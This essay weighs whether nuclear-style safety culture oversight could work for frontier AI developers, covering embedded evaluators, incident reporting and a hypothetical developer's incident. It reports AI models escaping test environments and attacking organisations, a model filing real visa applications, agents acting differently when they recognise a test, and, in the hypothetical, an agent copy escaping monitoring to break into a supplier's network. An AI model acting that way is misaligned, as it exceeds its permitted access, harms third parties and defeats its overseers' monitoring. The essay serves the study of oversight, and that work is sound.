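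The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

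These commitments do not cover how staff behave or whether they can object to a decision. The board committee could ask about both, and it is the only element that involves the top level of a company, which the NRC deals with only as a last resort. But the standards are internal, so each company apparently writes its own. If those standards are lax, an auditor may still have to report that the company meets them.

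The companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Choosing an auditor capable of judging a frontier developer would normally take longer than four weeks, so some companies may appoint an organisation that already works with them.

The accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, though it leaves room for later federal legislation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". INPO is also a form of self-policing, but it is backed by the NRC's authority as regulator.

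### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have given outsiders internal access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of independent evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the team to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.

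The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of its internal tools. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

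METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how these terms work in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it did so in detail.

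Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which is more than the public has ever learned from INPO's reports. They still cannot check METR's reasoning. The explanation is plausible but also convenient, because the same evidence might both help a competitor and embarrass the company.

OpenAI took a similar step in November 2026, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

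Neither company has said that its arrangement covers safety culture. Amodei's description comes close, because it involves checking whether a company follows its own safety practices, which is much of what an NRC inspector does. After months of working in the offices, METR's staff would almost certainly form a view of whether people feel able to object. But their expertise is in testing models, and neither company has announced interviews, focus groups or anything else like a safety culture assessment.

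SE Gyges, a critic who writes about AI, thinks the idea is close to a pretence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the METR team's arrival was announced, he argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is not independent. On the last point, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to rule out in a small field. INPO has a similar problem with reviewers on loan from other plants. Gyges's point about authority seems stronger, because an evaluator that the company can ask to leave has to consider how often to risk offending it.

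METR's six people at Anthropic can be compared with NRC resident inspectors, who also have desks on site. But a plant's owner cannot turn resident inspectors away, the NRC publishes most of what they find, and serious findings have set consequences. METR's people are at Anthropic by invitation, cover a company whose work changes far faster than a reactor's, and can do no more than publish their conclusions. They may learn more than a resident inspector about their host's plans and unreleased work, and they can criticize the company without showing that it broke a requirement. But if they reported that Anthropic's managers were ignoring warnings, the company would have no legal duty to respond.

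### What outsiders know about culture at AI developers

Very little of the public evidence is systematic. Nothing like INPO's 2010 survey or the British questionnaire seems to exist for AI companies. Developers that signed the EU's Code may be running the anonymous surveys it suggests, but they are not required to publish the results.

Most of what is known about safety culture inside AI developers comes from former employees. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI safety, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which is one of the resources the EU's Code now lists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

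The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Vox's report is better evidence than Leike's opinion because it rests on documents and describes something the company did. Because of the promise, former employees' earlier silence is weak evidence of what they thought.

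In a milder case at Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He said this about himself and society as well as the company, so it is difficult to treat as an accusation.

People who resign in public are not a random sample of the workforce, and they may have been wrong in the dispute that led them to leave. Those who stay may be biased too, because their salaries and shares depend on the company's success. The NRC has the same difficulty with allegations, but it can send inspectors to interview the people who did not complain.

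Companies' own accounts of their failures ought to be more informative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc reports that neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the expected EU investigations, though both had replied to the European Commission.

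The similar failures at two competitors in one summer might reflect a shared habit, such as trusting test environments that nobody had checked thoroughly. They might equally mean that the models had become capable enough to find gaps that careful people would have missed. An NRC team would try to tell which by asking whether anyone had noticed the gaps beforehand, whom they told, and what happened next. The Commission has asked the companies what they changed afterwards, but it has not published their answers.

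Disclosure is mildly encouraging, since a company with a very poor culture would try to hide such an incident. But the companies also had other reasons to disclose, because the victims might have spoken first and the Code gives signatories only five days to report a serious breach to the AI Office. Regularly publishing near misses, including those that no outsider could have discovered, would be a better sign. The Code calls for near-miss data only in reports of serious incidents that have already happened, and those reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.

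## Whether nuclear-style culture oversight could work for AI developers

Nobody has yet overseen an AI developer's culture the way the NRC or INPO oversees a plant's, so the case for trying it rests on comparison with the nuclear industry. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made an early comparison in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They called safety culture one of the most important human factors in preventing catastrophes, and their description of a good one (committed leaders, personal responsibility, open discussion without fear) closely matches the nuclear traits. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested that governments might require developers to score well on an independent safety culture assessment, citing the IAEA's assessments as its example.

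The idea gained attention after the incidents of 2026. In October, David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argued that releases of frontier models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as nuclear plants do (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Later that month, Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are "hostages of one another" and should learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself, in effect proposing an INPO for AI.

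Critics usually reply that AI and nuclear technology are too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the common objections: AI is software that spreads easily, it has countless uses, it changes very fast, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because it is worth knowing why. That is fair, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to copy the NRC.

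Many of these objections are aimed at comparisons with nuclear weapons. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) instead compare AI with civilian nuclear power, which they find the most direct parallel of the four industries they examined. In both industries, a company could cause an accident and be unable to pay for the damage.

The argument for copying nuclear oversight of culture depends on six premises:

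1. Serious AI failures stem partly from how developers make decisions.
2. People can describe a good culture for AI developers before accidents have taught them what it is.
3. Outsiders can observe that culture.
4. What they observe predicts harm.
5. An authority can respond in steps as the signs get worse.
6. Developers share enough of a common fate to police each other.

### Do developers' decisions cause failures?

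At Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, managers' decisions contributed to what went wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in other industries, where people inside the organisation often knew about the hazard but the organisation did not act. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Kroll and colleagues think the preconditions for this kind of failure, such as constant rush and an unwillingness to hear bad news, are widespread in technology companies.

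The AI incidents of 2026 give some support to this view. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that OpenAI had insufficient safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Other developers then quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Since they found these so quickly once they looked, they could probably have found them earlier.

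The main reason to doubt that culture oversight would work for AI developers is that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands AI models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Even careful staff might not have foreseen this. If most serious failures are this hard to foresee, a better safety culture would prevent few of them.

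But nobody had to foresee visa applications to decide that a model under test should not be able to submit forms on live government websites. An assessor would also want to know whether anyone noticed the first applications in May and what they did about it. With the qualifier "partly", the premise is probably the safest of the six.

### Describing a good culture before the accidents

The nuclear record is less helpful for AI because INSAG wrote about safety culture after Chernobyl and INPO wrote its principles after Davis-Besse, so both knew what they were trying to prevent. In *Safety culture for AI is important* (2023), David Manheim wrote that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which the AI field did not have. Most safety cultures also rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which he thought did not suit most AI risks. He added that people pay less attention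 to dangers that are rare, lie in the future or mainly threaten others.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about catastrophes from advanced AI, while Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk from hypothetical future systems as a distraction from present harms. But both groups want organisations where people can raise problems and leaders take them seriously. People who disagree about which accidents to expect may therefore still agree on some of the habits that would help prevent them.

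The 2026 failures of test environments also weaken the point about routines, because those environments are well suited to a checklist. Before each test, someone could confirm which networks the model can reach, who is watching it and how to stop it, much as operators check valve positions before starting a pump.

Other traits would need more rewriting. A plant can use the same maintenance procedure for decades, but a procedure for testing AI agents may be out of date by the next model, so telling staff to follow it could be poor advice. A version for AI developers might make one named person responsible for each procedure and for checking it again with every new model.

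In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Siméon Campos and colleagues list three elements of culture for developers: attention to risk in everyday decisions, freedom to speak up, and the example leaders set. They think speaking up is especially important at AI developers because staff may discover new risks by chance. A list this general is open to Schein's objection that it gives people little help with their actual work.

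Companies may also treat a list as a set of parts to install. Kroll and colleagues warn against this, giving the example of the official critic. Experiments on teams have found that appointing a devil's advocate does little when the others see the role as a formality. A good description of safety culture also does not guarantee good conduct. Roel Dobbe notes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Boeing made irresponsible design choices even though aviation is known for its safety culture.

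### What an outsider could see

The easiest way to judge a developer from outside is to read what it publishes, but this reveals little about its culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 developers, and eight of them scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50 per cent. xAI's score included credit for saying that it might survey its employees, and Anthropic's included credit for compulsory training in information security. These grades measure how much a company has written about culture, so a developer could quickly raise its score by adding a paragraph. Written policies did not prevent the failure of safety culture at Davis-Besse.

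Evaluators who work inside the companies could learn much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that auditors should ask whether a developer's culture actively looks for hidden weaknesses, and describes a scale from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial up to "generative" ones. This goes further than the IAEA, which advises regulators not to declare a whole culture good or bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends that assessors examine, at least, how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned.

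That minimum list does not include culture, but the assessors would also check whether the company fixed the problems they found. An assessor who spends six months watching a developer repair its monitoring system, or fail to, will learn a good deal about how the developer handles known problems.

A developer should be easier to study than a nuclear plant in one respect, because much of its work happens in writing, in chat channels, code reviews and lists of open tasks. An assessor with access to these records could trace a warning, with dates, from the engineer who first raised it to the manager who closed it. At a plant, much of this would have happened in conversation. But staff at a developer may start discussing warnings in person if they know that an assessor reads the chat.

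A more serious problem is that AI agents now do much of the work at these companies, so interviews with staff cover less of it. An engineer's questioning attitude does little good for code that no person reads. Kierans and colleagues cite the concern that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight.

People still decide what AI agents are allowed to do, which alarms somebody has to answer and whether to delay a release. If fewer people each make more of these decisions, their attitudes may matter more. People also still find problems that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

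Another reply is to apply some of these ideas to the agents themselves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) starts from the principles of organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents, such as constant attention to what might fail. Agents are in some ways easier to examine than people. An assessor could give an agent the same task 500 times, half of them with a tight deadline, and count how often it skips a safety check, which would be impossible with a maintenance worker. But an agent may behave better when it recognises a test, and the test would assess only the agent, not the managers who chose to trust it.

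Speed is another difficulty. The NRC published its main inspection report on Pilgrim 20 months after moving the plant to Column 4. In that time a frontier developer may replace its models several times and reorganise most of its teams, so a report that slow would be out of date when it appeared. The short routine assessments that NRC reviewers proposed in 2023 are a more realistic approach for AI developers.

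### Too few companies for statistics

The nuclear evidence that culture predicts safety is modest, and there are too few AI developers to produce even that much. With the 63 sites in INPO's survey, a correlation of about 0.25 was enough to be statistically significant. With six developers, it would have to reach about 0.81, and with 15, the most that the EU Code's drafters expected it to cover, about 0.51. The strongest correlation for the overall culture score in INPO's survey was 0.45, below both thresholds. So even if culture matters as much at AI developers as at nuclear plants, a comparison between companies would probably not show it.

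Collecting data for more years would help only slightly, because the companies would be the same ones and their methods would keep changing.

It would be better to compare teams within one company. A developer with 80 teams could survey them all, then count how often each team's agents exceeded their permissions or its safety fixes ran late over the next six months. With 80 teams, a correlation of 0.22 would be statistically significant. This would reveal little about the influence of senior managers, though, since their decisions affect every team at once. The study would also need the company's cooperation, and a company that found a strong link might not want to publish it.

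For now, the evidence that culture predicts harm at AI developers comes from other industries. It seems good enough for deciding where to look first, but it does not justify fining a company or delaying a model because of a survey score. *Affirmative safety* suggested requiring high scores, and this is the weakness of that proposal. Staff would also have a strong reason to give high scores if they knew that a low one could delay their product.

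### Responding in steps without Green and Red

The NRC can rate a pump failure Green or Red because its analysts can estimate how much the failure raised the chance of core damage. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an agent that escapes a test environment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick". It proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, modelled on the categories the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities.

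Existing laws differ on what counts as an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and New York has adopted California's definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A nuclear regulator that could not require a report on an event like that would have very little evidence to use in overseeing safety culture.

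Some partial scales exist. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts harm into 13 types and grades each from negligible to catastrophic, but it is a research tool that relies on public reports and uses a language model for the grading. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) by how much they let a user do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). This rating would not help grade an agent that hacks another company by itself.

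In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well such criteria work. They wrote an eight-part procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. The procedure escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three, including a failure to pass on a credible warning of danger to the public. Discarding that case may be right for a procedure about international emergencies, but someone studying safety culture would want to look at it first.

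They also found that severity scales miss harm that builds up gradually. At the peak of one episode, people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. Each image might rate as moderate, but their combined harm was severe. The NRC deals with a similar problem by counting the causes of Green findings.

An authority could escalate its response to repeated events without calculating risk. Alejandro Ortega notes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) that the NRC requires plants to report many events based only on their type. In 2024, for instance, a utility reported that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although no accident had occurred. A list of reportable AI events might include an agent reaching a network that the test was meant to block, or monitoring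 being off for more than eight hours. The first such event in a year could require a written explanation, the second a meeting with the board, and the third an outside assessment.

This would be crude, because it would treat a harmless lapse and a narrowly avoided accident alike. But it would be hard to dispute, and it would give the authority some data to build a proper scale from. Writing the list in advance also avoids a problem that Ortega admits in the paper's own scheme. That scheme depends on the safety claims developers make, so it gives them a reason to claim as little as possible.

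Someone also has to carry out these steps. The EU has an authority with real powers. In the United States, Hoefer reports, the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a single body to set standards and certify compliance, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Their support removes one obstacle, but building such a body could be slow, given that the NRC introduced the Action Matrix 21 years after Three Mile Island.

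### Would developers police each other?

Bhardwaj's case for self-regulation is close to the one Rees made about nuclear operators. If one AI company causes a disaster, the public and the government may turn against all of them. Some developers seem to see this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that the industry might have to pace development. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In 2023, Manheim had contrasted AI companies with nuclear operators and airlines, where everything stops if there is a safety problem, but OpenAI has now stopped model training over one, at least for a while.

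Suppose two developers each need three more months to test a model properly. They face the prisoner's dilemma in the headline. Both would be better off if both waited, but if only one waits, the other will win customers and investors by releasing early. Neither wants to be the one that waited, so both release early. City Journal calls the AI industry "wired for competition, not collaboration", and sees this as the biggest hurdle to self-regulation.

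Utilities rarely face this choice. A company that shuts a reactor for a month loses a month's income, but it does not permanently lose customers to its neighbour. An accident at one AI developer might help its rivals, if customers decide that the rivals are safer. Developers would probably all suffer from a catastrophe, but they may profit from each other's smaller failures, which are the kind INPO mostly deals with.

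Peer review would also be harder to staff. Utilities can lend each other engineers without revealing much, but an OpenAI researcher on loan to review Google could learn what Google plans to build next. INPO has fewer than four staff for each American reactor, even counting the 60 or so people Gallier reports are on loan to it, so reviewing six companies would not take many people. But the reviewers would have to understand frontier development and not work for a competitor.

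The advocacy group Public Citizen argues that industry self-regulation can't work. When Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance after the Hugging Face breach, the group replied that the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute" for government action (Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*). INPO's history mostly supports this, since INPO has always been backed by the NRC's authority. Oil companies, which felt less strongly that an accident at one would hurt them all, set up a much weaker body.

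The best answer is to make oversight compulsory rather than rely on developers' goodwill. An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It notes that every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but that the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* adds that each company would have a seat on the board, the supervising agency would approve the independent directors, and developers would lend safety staff to help write the audit rules.

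Compulsory membership would solve a problem that INPO now has. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. A new AI developer with little to lose would have even less reason to volunteer.

Financial incentives could supply some of the missing pressure. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern themselves. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers with good practices, and that a liability cap, like the one US law gives nuclear operators, could encourage developers to take part. But a cap also reduces what a careless company could lose, so the certificate would have to be hard to get.

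### One incident and four tools

Suppose a developer called Marlow is about to release a coding agent. In March, an engineer files a report that Marlow's monitoring system cannot track what the agent does when it hands work to copies of itself. A colleague confirms the problem in April. The engineer's manager raises it at the release meeting on 2 May, but the head of product decides to fix it after the launch because a competitor plans to release a similar agent the following week.

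On 20 May, an agent working for a customer splits its task among several copies. One copy breaks into a medical supplier's network to get a file. Nobody is hurt, but the supplier cannot take orders for two days. Marlow learns of the incident when the supplier calls.

If the government had published a statement of expectations like the NRC's, that developers should fix safety problems promptly and put safety ahead of schedule, the manager could have quoted it at the meeting. That might have helped a little, but the head of product could have answered that the risk was small and the fix was only weeks away. Afterwards, officials would have had a shared vocabulary for their questions, but no power to penalise Marlow for its answers.

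**Causes assigned to incident reports.** Marlow would have to report the incident and classify its cause. If it could choose its own wording, it might write "unexpected agent behaviour". An NRC inspector would probably choose "problem identification and resolution", because staff had found the gap and nobody had closed it. If three of Marlow's other reports that year listed the same cause, officials would have a reason to ask why.

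This works only if the incident has to be reported. It probably would not have to be under California's definition, since nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive Marlow. Someone other than Marlow would also have to check the stated cause, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Even if both problems were solved, one developer might produce only a handful of reports a year, too few for the NRC's counting method unless near misses were included.

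**An assessment triggered by the incident.** A small outside team arrives in June, reads the engineer's report and the notes of the release meeting, and interviews randomly chosen staff from several teams. It finds that staff reported 40 monitoring problems in the past six months and that Marlow put off dealing with 31 of them until after a release. People in three teams say they cannot remember a safety problem ever delaying a launch. The assessors can now say that the decision of 2 May was normal for Marlow and not one manager's mistake.

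They might recommend that no agent be released with a known gap in its monitoring unless an executive outside the product division signs off on the release. Kroll and colleagues argue that such prior commitments are decisive because staff no longer have to win the same argument before every launch. The authority would then need to return in the autumn to check whether anyone had refused to sign.

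**Protected reporting** is the only one of these tools that could readily have prevented the accident, because the engineer knew about the gap two months earlier. But a ban on retaliation alone would have changed nothing, since the engineer did speak up and nobody punished her. Similarly, before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers warned against launching in the cold and managers overruled them.

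She had nowhere else to report the decision. With a protected channel to the regulator or to Marlow's board, she could have reported it on 3 May, which would have left 17 days for someone to read the report, understand it and act. The NRC has inspectors on site who can look at a problem the same afternoon, and an AI regulator would need people who could respond almost as fast.

The tools depend on different parts of the argument:

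| Premise | Published expectation | Causes in reports | Assessment after an incident | Protected reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions contribute to failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A good culture can be described in advance | Yes | Only in broad categories | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can observe it | No | Only through records | Yes | No |
| The signs predict harm | No | Yes, if the counts serve as warnings | No | No |
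| An authority can respond in steps | No | Yes | Yes | It must at least act on a report |
| Developers share a common fate | No | No | No | No |

None of the four requires developers to police each other, and only counting causes depends on prediction. A government could therefore begin with protected reporting and assessments after serious incidents, even if it doubted that a survey could predict which developer would fail next or that competitors would review each other honestly. It would still have to decide which incidents are serious enough to require an assessment. No law in California or New York yet does that for an incident like Marlow's.
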